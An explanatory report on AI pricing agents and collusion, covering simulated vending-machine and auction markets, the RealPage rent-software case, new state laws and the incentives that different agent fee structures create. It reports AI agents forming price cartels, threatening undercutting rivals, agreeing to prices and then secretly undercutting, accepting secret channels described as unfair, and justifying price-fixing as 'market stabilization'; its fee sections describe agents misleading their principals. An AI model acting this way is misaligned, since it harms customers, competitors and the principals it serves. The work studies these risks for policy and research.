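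In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, OpenAI's o3 model read the logs of each game and rated the illegality of the agents' conduct on a scale of up to 10. Across 13 models, the share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with o3 itself at 51%. These ratings are a language model's judgment of the agents' conduct and don't measure how much more the buyers paid.

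The ratings also cover deals between buyers and sellers. In a game where sellers couldn't message one another, Claude Opus 4 arranged with a buyer to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64. They traded at the midpoint, 52, and did the same thing six times. A low ask and a high bid make the pair more likely to trade with each other than with anyone else, which may harm the traders they shut out. o3 gave the game 9 out of 10. But a high rating is not always evidence of a cartel, because a buyer and a seller have to agree on a price in any ordinary sale, and here both profited.

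### The vending-machine cartels

In Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, each agent spends a simulated year running a vending machine at the same location as its rivals. The agents set prices and buy stock, and they can email, trade with and pay one another. Their instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in which all three of its rivals agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to the website Claude World.

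A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, also tried to hold its cartels together. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which it agreed to coordinate prices and then raised its prices for its main drinks by about 34%. It frequently threatened agents that undercut the agreed price. It told one of them that it and a partner had "far deeper reserves" for a price war, and asked that agent to restore its prices. Such a threat may be empty, as some agents' talk of retaliation was in Tran and Yu's tests.

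Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though with so few runs a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 may have formed more cartels partly because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents. But after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails, Fable 5 still sent emails about coordination at more than double Opus 4.8's rate. Despite proposing price-fixing, Fable 5 finished the Arena runs behind both rivals.

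Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option, so an agent has a strong incentive to undercut an agreed price. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and all three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol persuaded the others to charge no less than $2.15, and as soon as they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and gave it the chance to take most of the sales. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Sol finished first, with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

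### How far the set-up produces the result

All of these markets were simulated, and the agents' goal in each was to maximise profit. That goal is realistic, because a shop would want much the same from its own pricing agent. Some of the additions to it are less realistic, such as the threat of decommissioning and the order to do whatever it takes. In the LessWrong auctions, the agent was also told that it was solely an "execution algorithm" and that another system handled risk checks, which may have discouraged it from considering whether its conduct was legal. The post did not test the effect of telling agents to comply with competition law and not coordinate prices, but lists this as future work.

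Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested agents without an instruction to maximise, but in games rather than markets. They offered agents a secret channel to one other player and told them plainly that it was unfair to everyone else. Ten of the 12 models accepted every time. When they removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, nine of the ten still accepted every time, while DeepSeek-R1's rate fell to 68%. The instruction mattered more when they offered a secret hint about strategy. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hint with the instruction, but only 14% of the time without it. The rules and scoring stayed the same throughout, so the agents could still see what counted as winning.

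The channel itself may also encourage collusion. A channel that connects only competing sellers has few honest uses, and Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take it as a hint to collude. This explanation is less convincing for the vending machine agents, because they could also use email to buy and sell goods.

Whether an agent accepts a secret channel can also depend on how the channel is described. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every secret channel that Zeng and Rudzicz called unfair but accepted every one they described neutrally. It had also refused tools that were openly available to all players, so unfairness can't fully explain its refusals.

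Many of the vending agents knew that they were in a simulation, and some used this to justify what they did. Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices by message. Another time, it declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules." An agent that reasons this way might be more careful in a real market, where it would expect real penalties. But knowing that price-fixing is illegal did not reliably stop Fable 5. It called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization."

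## When rivals use the same model or the same provider

The two phone-case shops could share pricing technology in several ways. They might each rent the same language model and write their own instructions for it. They would then share only the model's tendencies, and neither shop would learn anything about the other. They might both subscribe to a pricing service that collects data from each shop and recommends prices to both, so one shop's private data can affect the other's price. Or they might hand their sales to a single operator, which can choose the two supposedly competing prices together.

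### Copies that choose alike

Copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When Anthropic asked agents running on one model to build a computer game together, 18 of 30 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

This tendency could help sellers settle on a price without exchanging messages, because a seller can guess what a rival running on the same model will do by considering what it would do itself. In the simulated markets in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), sellers running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at a price of 3.00 all 220 times, and sellers running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at 2.50 all 220 times.

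The shared guess can also be bad. The monopoly price in Lee's market was 2.05, and most groups of Gemini sellers quickly lowered their prices from 3.00. But in 4 of 20 runs all four sellers stayed at 3.00, which left customers worse off than a cartel charging the monopoly price would have. So many customers left that each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

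Copies can also abandon an arrangement at the same moment. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The agents, which could talk to one another, settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. In a market, customers would benefit if sellers did this. If both phone-case shops cut their price from $30 to $29 together, each earns $199.50 instead of the $399 it would have earned by cutting alone, and both have a reason to cut again.

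An agent that knew its rival was an exact copy in an identical position might reason differently. It might conclude that the rival would choose the same price, so it would earn $200 by charging $30 or $199.50 by charging $29. It would then stay at $30 even if the shops competed only once. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. The standard objection is that one shop's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that $29 earns more than $30 whichever of the two prices the rival charges. Real rivals are also rarely exact copies, since their instructions, costs and sales records differ. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use for similar reasons. Neither Fish and colleagues nor Lee told agents that a rival was running on the same model, so their experiments don't show whether pricing agents reason this way.

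### Sellers that differ in patience or information

When sellers differ in patience, whether they can keep prices high depends on the least patient one. If one phone-case shop has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.3, the second will undercut a $30 price however patient the first is, because sustaining that price requires both to have a discount factor of at least 0.5.

Information matters because a seller can't punish a cut it doesn't notice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* models this with a probability *ρ* that a seller's rival detects a price cut. Let *C* be the seller's profit per period when both keep prices high, *D* its profit when it undercuts and *N* its profit at the competitive price. If a detected cut brings competitive prices forever, the seller has no reason to undercut when

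*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *N*)).

For the phone-case shops, *D* is $399, *C* is $200 and *N* is zero. The required discount factor is about 0.50 if the rival always notices a cut, 0.67 if it notices half the time and 0.91 if it notices one time in ten. If the rival never notices, no amount of patience is enough, so a shop that can't watch its competitor is likely to be undercut.

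*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested these predictions with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in a two-seller market like Fish and colleagues', where the competitive price is 1.47. The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient sellers one of 0. Over ten runs of each pairing, two patient sellers charged 1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price, while two impatient sellers charged the competitive price. Pairs with one patient and one impatient seller averaged 1.62, 10% above the competitive price.

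Unequal information had a similar effect. When both sellers were patient but only one could see the other's past prices, prices averaged 1.58, or 7% above the competitive price. In one of these runs, the seller without the data stayed at 1.60 and the other settled at 1.55, as the model would predict.

The paper concludes that differences between sellers weaken collusion, but its experiments don't separate the effect of those differences from the effects of impatience or missing data. The mixed pair's 10% is close to halfway between the results for two patient and two impatient sellers, as one would expect if each impatient seller brought prices down. In a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price and two impatient ones charged 29% below it. The mixed pair charged 36% above it, well over the midpoint of 14%, which gives no sign that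 the mismatch itself lowers prices.

The information experiment has the same weakness, because it had no pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that hiding each seller's prices from the other would also have lowered prices. With GPT-5-mini, hiding prices from one seller reduced the price elevation only from 57% to 42%.

Pairing the DeepSeek model with a Q-learning program had a larger effect. The two never settled on a stable price within 1,000 rounds. The lower of their final prices averaged 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% when it kept learning.

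A difference in model size, by contrast, hardly affected the price. When the 32-billion-parameter model competed with a 14-billion-parameter version, they took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but still charged 21% above the competitive price. In one run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices. The smaller model eventually settled near 1.80, and the larger one undercut it slightly, at 1.75, without starting a price war. A market is therefore not necessarily competitive just because some sellers have better models than others.

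### Mixing models from different companies

Lee tested the effect of mixing models in a market with four sellers. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, all with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Sellers saw one another's prices but could not send messages, and their instructions were a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt.

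Lee tested eleven combinations of four sellers, who used either the same model, two models with two sellers each, or four different models. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. Lee measured average profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. A score below 0 means sellers earned less than they would have by competing, which can happen when prices are too low or so high that customers leave.

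| Sellers | Average price | Profit score | Runs with stable prices, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
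| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Some of the low scores come from bad pricing rather than competition. The four GPT sellers earned less than the competitive profit because their prices usually drifted far above the monopoly level. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last. GPT sellers also made other sellers' prices less stable. Prices became stable in 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers and in 102 of 120 without them.

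Mixed markets scored 0.31 on average and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee argues that the effect of mixing depends on which models are combined. Two Gemini sellers with two DeepSeek sellers scored 0.73, while the uniform Gemini and DeepSeek markets averaged 0.48. Two Claude sellers with two DeepSeek sellers scored 0.33, while the uniform Claude and DeepSeek markets averaged 0.52. Gemini sellers opened at the highest price and adjusted it a lot for about 30 periods, then mostly stopped while prices were still high.

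These comparisons are at most suggestive. None of the six effects of combining two models remains statistically significant after Lee corrects for multiple comparisons, and the effect of combining Gemini with GPT changed direction between the two days of the experiment. Profit fell most clearly in the market with one of each model, to near the competitive level, but after correction that reduction is significant in only one of Lee's two tests.

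In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept prices higher, but the DeepSeek sellers gained more. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and each DeepSeek seller earned more than each Gemini seller by 28% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm holds up the price and others profit by charging slightly less. The ranking is not completely consistent, since Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek in the market with one of each.

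The leader rarely retaliated. After period 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18% of the time. Small cuts were therefore profitable, which makes it doubtful that a threat of retaliation was keeping prices high. Tran and Yu forced a seller to make a large cut, but Lee did not, so how Lee's sellers would respond to one is unknown.

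Other experiments also give little reason to rely on a variety of models as a safeguard. Lee cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who paired models from different companies in a market where two firms chose quantities, and found about as much collusion as between copies of the same model. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auctions, mixed groups of GPT and Claude sellers got prices between those of the all-GPT and all-Claude groups. All of these results come from a few models and prompts, and Lee expects his ranking of models to become outdated quickly.

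### One agent for both shops

If both phone-case shops hire the same sales agent, they can reach the monopoly price without dealing with each other. Bernheim and Whinston (1985) showed this in *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*. In their model, each firm decides separately how to pay the agent and considers only its own profit.

Suppose two shops use the same agent, and each lets the agent set the shop's price and keep the profit from the shop's sales in return for a fixed fee of $200 per period. The agent owes $400 in total. The shops' combined profit is $400 if both charge $30 and less at any other price, so the agent charges $30 at both shops and just breaks even.

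One shop might want to change its contract so that the agent undercuts the other shop. If the agent charged $29 for the first shop's cases, they would bring in $399. But the agent would lose the $200 it had been making on the second shop's cases and would still owe that shop its fixed payment. The first shop would have to pay the agent $200 to make up for this, leaving itself $199, which is less than it had before. The agent loses money when one shop's price cut takes sales from the other, so it makes the shop that wants the cut cover that loss.

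Leaving the agent doesn't help either. A shop that sold its own cases would have to compete with the agent selling the other shop's, and the price would fall to $10. So neither shop can gain by changing its arrangement alone, even though they never agreed on a price or threatened each other. This result doesn't depend on the shops being patient, since it holds even if they sell only once. But both shops have to choose the same agent. If both currently sell for themselves, neither gains by being the only one to hire it.

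An AI operator could easily take on this role, since the same system can represent thousands of firms. But in Bernheim and Whinston's result, the agent's pay depends on both firms' profits. An operator that charges a fixed subscription has no direct stake in its clients' profits, so it would need another reason to keep their prices up.

### One pricing program for many firms

Harrington (2022) reached a less alarming conclusion in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*. In his model, a developer designs a pricing program to maximise its own profit, and competing firms decide separately whether to buy it. The shared program doesn't reduce competition, but it makes prices respond more strongly to changes in demand, which raises the firms' profits at customers' expense, especially when their products are close substitutes.

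The phone-case market shows why such a developer might not try to create a cartel. A shop will pay no more for the program than it adds to the shop's profit. Suppose the program always charges $30. If one shop has bought it, the other can earn $200 by buying it too, or $399 by declining it and charging $29. Even if the program were free, using it would reduce the second shop's profit by $199. Bernheim and Whinston's agent avoids this problem because it can lower its price when a client leaves. Whether a shared provider leads to high prices therefore depends partly on how its prices respond to firms that don't use it.

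Assad and colleagues (2024), whom Lee cites, found that German petrol stations with one local competitor earned higher margins after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* takes this as a sign that collusion may require similar algorithms. However, Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices, so the result doesn't show that competing stations used the same program.

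A provider can also help firms carry out an agreement. In hub-and-spoke collusion, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a shared supplier, customer or adviser (the hub). A classic example is the US Supreme Court case *Interstate Circuit* (1939), in which a cinema manager in Texas wrote to eight film distributors and asked them to require minimum ticket prices. His letter named all eight as recipients, so each knew what he had asked of the others. The court inferred from the distributors' conduct that they had agreed among themselves, even without evidence that they had spoken to one another.

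### The RealPage case

RealPage is the largest provider of software that recommends rents to US apartment landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) describes the lawsuit as among the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software.

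The Justice Department alleges in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) that two of RealPage's products collected confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors. The software allegedly calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data, and its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. Landlords who used the products also discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage organised.

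The government claimed that the landlords and RealPage had agreed to share sensitive information. It separately claimed that each landlord, by adopting the software, had agreed with RealPage to align its prices with those of competitors. This second claim rested on each landlord's contract with RealPage rather than on a direct agreement between landlords. In a later filing about the landlord Pinnacle, the Justice Department said that landlords understood the software was likely to align their prices.

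RealPage was more like a pricing service than like Bernheim and Whinston's agent, because it recommended rents that landlords could reject. The difference shrinks when a landlord turns on a feature that accepts recommendations automatically. If competing landlords all do this, one company's software in effect sets their rents.

It is unclear how much the software raised rents. Prosecutors said one landlord had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting it, according to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation led dozens of tenants to sue. Without a comparison to similar buildings that didn't use RealPage, this figure doesn't show how much of the increase the software caused. A lawyer for RealPage said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The settlement ended the federal case against RealPage without a trial, and the Justice Department's *Proposed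 Final Judgment* (2025) states that it is not an admission by either side.

### What the settlement changed

In May 2026, a federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement restricts the data RealPage's software uses to recommend a particular rent more tightly than the data RealPage uses to train its models.

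When recommending a rent, the software can generally use only the landlord's own private data and public information. But a building without enough history of its own can borrow data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. Competing buildings with different owners can't borrow the same data, since this could align their rents.

RealPage can train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. It can't train on private rent data, except for a model that predicts whether tenants will accept a renewal offer. Its existing models can account for differences between states but not between smaller areas, and any new models must be nationwide. The Justice Department reasoned that landlords compete in local markets, which are usually smaller than a state.

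RealPage must also change how the software makes recommendations. If recommendations can go 5% above the ceiling, they must also be able to go 5% below the floor, and each landlord must choose the percentage. Landlords must set their own rules for automatic acceptance, and RealPage can't reward them for following its advice. RealPage can no longer survey landlords for private market data or host discussions of pricing strategy. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months. The order lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four.

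These rules restrict the sharing of private data, but rents could still be high without it. The software can still use competitors' advertised rents, and Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high using only their own results and their rivals' past prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* presents its information experiment as support for the settlement, but the experiment matches the settlement only loosely. The experiment hid one seller's past prices from the other, while the settlement restricts private data and leaves public prices visible.

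*When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes the same risk in AI agents that learn from shared supplier data or take competitors' prices from a common feed. It advises companies that use such agents to treat the settlement as a template for compliance. But some terms suit only the rental market. The Justice Department chose the age limit for training data to fit apartment leases, which most commonly last 12 months. A year-old lease may be a poor guide to current rents, but in a market where prices rarely change, year-old data could still reveal what a competitor charges today.

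Renters also brought a class action for damages against RealPage and many landlords. The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced settlements worth $359,925,000 for people who rented apartments covered by the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported in November that the court had approved the deal.

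Some states are still pursuing their own claims and told the court in September that the federal settlement with RealPage did not make those claims moot (Monterose, 2026, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Twenty-five states backed an appeal against private settlements that could prevent state authorities from seeking damages (Perlman, 2026, *States Back AGs' 6th Circ. Bid To Keep RealPage Rent Claims*).

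### State laws on shared pricing algorithms

California amended its main competition law, the Cartwright Act, to cover shared pricing algorithms in any industry, effective January 2026. The amendment defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. Using or distributing one is illegal as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor coerces someone into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. According to FBT Gibbons, coercive use is illegal in itself, so a plaintiff would not need to prove harm to competition.

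The definition doesn't require the data to be private, so it might cover two shops that use the same language model to respond to each other's public prices. But using such an algorithm is not enough to break the law. If the shops chose the model independently and nobody coerced them, the amendment would probably not apply, even if their prices stayed high.

New York's law is narrower because it covers only rental housing, but the law firm Patterson Belknap describes it as a ban on algorithmic pricing in that market. In response, RealPage asked a court to block enforcement of the law.

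## What each kind of fee rewards

In the pricing experiments, the agents were told to earn as much as possible for the sellers they represented. An agent that negotiates a sale may also be influenced by its operator's fee, and some fees conflict with the principal's interests more than others. The calculations below assume that an agent does whatever earns its operator the most on average. An AI agent may know nothing about its operator's fee, so the calculations describe the operator's incentive rather than what any particular agent will do.

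### Holding out for a better price

The seller of the bicycle will accept no less than $60. The seller's agent has an offer of $80 and could hold out for $90, at some risk that the buyer walks away. Suppose the seller pays the operator a 5% commission. At $80, the operator earns $4 and the seller keeps $76, which is $16 above the minimum. At $90, the operator earns $4.50 and the seller keeps $85.50, which is $25.50 above the minimum. If the buyer walks away, neither gains anything.

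Let *r* be the risk of losing the sale. Holding out gives the seller an average gain of (1 − *r*) × $25.50, which beats a guaranteed $16 if *r* is below about 37%. It gives the operator an average of (1 − *r*) × $4.50, which beats a guaranteed $4 only if *r* is below about 11%. At a risk of 25%, the seller should hold out, but the operator earns more if its agent takes the $80.

The limits differ because the commission counts from a price of zero, while the seller's gain counts from $60. An extra $10 is a small addition to an $80 price and a large addition to a $16 gain. With a commission rate *c*, a reservation price *R*, a current offer *p* and a hoped-for price *p*′, the highest risks worth taking are

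seller: (1 − *c*)(*p*′ − *p*) / ((1 − *c*)*p*′ − *R*)

operator: (*p*′ − *p*) / *p*′

The operator's limit doesn't depend on the commission rate. Doubling the commission to 10% would leave that limit at 11% but raise the seller's to 43%, so a higher rate makes the disagreement worse. The two limits are equal if *R* is zero, so a percentage commission suits a seller who has no use for an unsold item, such as a hotel with an empty room tonight.

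With a flat fee of $4, the operator earns the same at $80 and $90, so it never gains from holding out. With a share-of-gain fee, it earns 20% of the amount above $60, which is $4 at $80 and $6 at $90, and the seller keeps the other 80%. Both earn 50% more at the higher price, so both should accept up to a one-in-three risk of losing the sale to hold out for $90.

| Fee | Operator earns at $80 and $90 | Seller gains at $80 and $90 | Seller's highest risk | Operator's highest risk |
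|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% commission | $4.00 and $4.50 | $16.00 and $25.50 | 37% | 11% |
| Flat fee of $4 | $4.00 and $4.00 | $16.00 and $26.00 | 38% | 0% |
| 20% share of gain | $4.00 and $6.00 | $16.00 and $24.00 | 33% | 33% |

Even a share-of-gain fee doesn't make the operator's and client's interests identical. An operator with thousands of clients can lose a third of its sales and still come out ahead on average, but someone selling one bicycle to pay this month's rent may prefer a guaranteed $80 to a chance at more.

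The operator's incentive also depends on what bargaining costs. With a 5% commission, raising the price by $10 earns the operator 50 cents, so it loses money by continuing to bargain if the extra effort costs more than that, even with no risk of losing the sale. A human broker's time easily costs more. If another round of messages costs a software operator only a few cents, this part of the conflict of interest is smaller.

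### The buyer's agent

A percentage commission rises with the price, so it gives the seller's agent a weak reason to seek a better price for the seller, but it also gives the buyer's agent a reason to seek a worse price for the buyer. Suppose the seller asks for $80, and the buyer's agent could hold out for $70. The buyer values the bicycle at $100 and pays her agent's operator 5% on top of the price. She would gain $16 at $80 and $26.50 at $70, so she should accept a risk of up to about 40% of losing the deal to get the lower price. The operator would earn $4 at $80 but only $3.50 at $70, so it does better at $80 even if the seller is certain to accept $70.

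The operator would earn even more if the price rose. At $95.24, the buyer pays $100 including the commission and gains nothing, while the operator earns $4.76.

The other fees work as they do for the seller's agent. With a flat fee, the buyer's operator gains nothing from a lower price, so it will not risk the sale. If the fee is 20% of the amount by which the price falls below $100, the operator earns $4 at $80 and $6 at $70, so it and the buyer again have the same limit of one-third.

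### When both agents respond to their fees

If both operators earn flat fees, both want a sale at any price. The advantage is that neither agent will risk a worthwhile deal for a slightly better price. But the agents will also favor deals that should not happen. Suppose the buyer values the bicycle at only $50 and the seller's reservation price is still $60. A sale at $55 costs each of them $5, plus a $4 fee. The principals lose $18 in total, $8 of which goes to the operators.

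The agents could complete this sale only by exceeding their principals' limits or persuading the principals to change them. The seller's agent might report that the bicycle is worth less than the seller thought, while the buyer's agent warns that similar ones are becoming scarce. Percentage commissions reward such a sale as well, since the operators earn nothing if there is no sale.

When both operators earn a percentage commission, neither wants a low price. If the buyer's reservation price is $100 and the agents settle on $95.24, the seller gains $30.48, the operators earn $4.76 each and the buyer gains nothing. This can happen without a secret message or an agreement, because the seller's agent asks for more and the buyer's agent has no financial reason to refuse. The buyer is harmed by her agent's conflict of interest, but the two agents have not necessarily colluded.

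Equal share-of-gain fees keep the operators opposed, because one can earn more from a sale only if the other earns less. If each earns 20% of its principal's gain, their combined fee at a price *p* is 0.2(*p* − 60) + 0.2(100 − *p*), which is $8 at any price. A sale between a buyer who would pay at most $50 and a seller who wants at least $60 can't produce a gain for both principals, so it can't earn both operators a fee.

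This works only if the two rates are equal. If the seller's operator earns 10% and the buyer's earns 20%, their combined fee is $6 at a price of $80 and $7 at $70. The buyer's operator could then afford to pay the seller's operator to accept the lower price. Share-of-gain fees also make both agents tougher bargainers, so they may lose some deals that agents on flat fees would have closed.

### Subscriptions and payment by the other side

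An operator that charges a subscription earns the same this month whether its agent buys the bicycle for $70, buys it for $90 or advises against buying it. The operator has no reason to push for a bad deal, but also no immediate reason to bargain hard. It can also save money by using a cheaper model or fewer rounds of negotiation.

An operator that charges a subscription mainly has an incentive to get customers to renew. Since a customer can't tell from one price how well the agent bargained, she may judge the service by how many purchases it completes. The operator then has much the same incentive as under a flat fee, which is to complete more purchases. But a company that negotiates hundreds of similar supply contracts can compare results and cancel a subscription to a poor negotiator.

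A buyer's operator that earns 5% of the price gains from a higher price, whether the buyer or the seller pays the fee. But commissions from sellers also affect which seller the agent recommends. Suppose one bicycle costs $75 and its seller pays a 2% commission, while an equally good one costs $80 and its seller pays 5%. The operator earns $1.50 from the first and $4 from the second. If its agent chooses the second, the operator earns $2.50 more and the buyer pays $5 more.

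Charging sellers the same flat fee would remove this reason to choose the more expensive bicycle, but the agent would still have a reason to ignore sellers that pay nothing. The buyer may also think the service is free even though the price includes part of the fee. A seller who needs $60 after paying a 5% commission must charge at least $63.16. If the buyer would pay no more than $62, the commission prevents a sale that would have benefited both.

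### Misstating the reservation price

A share-of-gain fee depends on the principal's reservation price, which only the principal knows, so a seller can reduce the fee by claiming a higher one. If the seller claims $75 instead of $60 and the item sells for $80, a fee of 20% of the gain falls from $4 to $1.

This can lead the agent to take more risk than the seller would want. The operator would earn $1 at $80 and $3 at $90, so it should accept a risk of up to 67% of losing the sale to hold out for $90. The seller would gain $19 at $80 and $27 at $90, so it should accept a risk of no more than about 30%. The agent would also reject an offer of $70 that the seller would have been happy to take.

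The operator, by contrast, has an incentive to persuade the seller to name a low figure. If the seller says $50, the fee on an $80 sale rises to $6. The agent also has a reason to accept an offer of $55, which earns the operator $1 but leaves the seller $6 worse off than keeping the bicycle. An operator that provides both the valuation and the negotiator can easily suggest a low figure.

The operator could instead earn a share of the difference between the sale price and an outside benchmark, such as the average price of similar bicycles that month. Neither side could change the fee by misstating a reservation price, but the operator might earn money just because this bicycle was better than average. List prices make poor benchmarks for the buyer's agent. If its operator earns 20% of the discount, a seller can raise the list price to $120 and then agree to $90. The operator collects $6 for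 the $30 discount, even if the seller would have accepted $80.

### Estate agents selling their own homes

Estate agents offer some evidence from real markets on how people respond to commissions. An agent earns a small part of any increase in the price when selling a client's house, but keeps the whole increase when selling their own.

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared real estate agents' sales of their own homes with their sales of clients' homes. After adjusting for the houses' recorded features, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. They argue that agents use their better knowledge of the market to persuade clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly.

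On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. With a typical US commission of 6%, split equally between the two sides' agents, the seller's agent would earn $333 of that and the client would keep $10,434. The agent would also have to keep showing the house to get the higher price, and so has a reason to recommend the first reasonable offer.

But agents may own better houses, in ways that a buyer would notice on a visit but a database of bedrooms and floor areas leaves out. Levitt and Syverson recognised this problem. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) investigated it in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, using the written descriptions in property listings in Atlanta and Phoenix. They used a statistical procedure to select more than 1,000 words that helped predict either a house's price or whether an agent owned it, whereas Levitt and Syverson had used a list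 of 61 words and phrases.

Before controlling for the descriptions, Liu and colleagues found a premium for agents' own homes of 3.3% in Atlanta and 4.0% in Phoenix, close to the earlier result. Controlling for the descriptions reduced the premium to 1.7% in Phoenix, and in Atlanta it was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers compared houses within smaller neighbourhoods, the Phoenix premium fell from 3.5% to 1.5% with the new word list, but only to 2.7% with Levitt and Syverson's. Controlling for descriptions shuffled randomly among the houses hardly changed the premium, so the reduction came from the information in each house's description and not simply from adding hundreds of variables.

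Liu and colleagues also found little sign that real estate agents took longer to sell their own homes than their clients' homes. The difference was not significant in Atlanta, and in Phoenix it was significant only during the housing bust of 2007 to 2009. This weakens the explanation that agents hold out for better offers on their own homes, because holding out should usually take longer.

The descriptions may hide part of the conflict, though. Listings for agents' own homes often included the word "new", which suggests that agents make modest improvements before they sell. If clients would have profited from the same improvements and their agents didn't suggest them, poor advice still accounts for some of the premium that the descriptions explain. But improvements cost money, so the higher sale price overstates what the agents gained.

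The 3.7% is probably higher than what clients lose because of commissions. Agents who sell their own houses also differ from clients in knowledge and perhaps in patience, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fee.

### How brokers keep their commissions high

Operators can also collude over the fee itself, as rival sellers with both principals as their customers. The typical commission of US estate agents stayed at 6% for decades, although there were many agents, it was easy to become one, and technology had changed the work. This is puzzling because a high price is harder to sustain among many sellers. In the simple market with the phone-case shops, 1,000 sellers would need a discount factor of 0.999 to sustain one.

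*Collusion in Brokered Markets* (Hatfield, Kominers and Lowery, 2019) offers an explanation based on brokers' need to work with one another. In its model, brokers post prices, then buyers and sellers choose brokers, and finally each broker decides which others to work with. If one broker offers a discount, the others can immediately refuse to work with it. Its buyers then see only the houses of its own sellers, so few customers want the discount.

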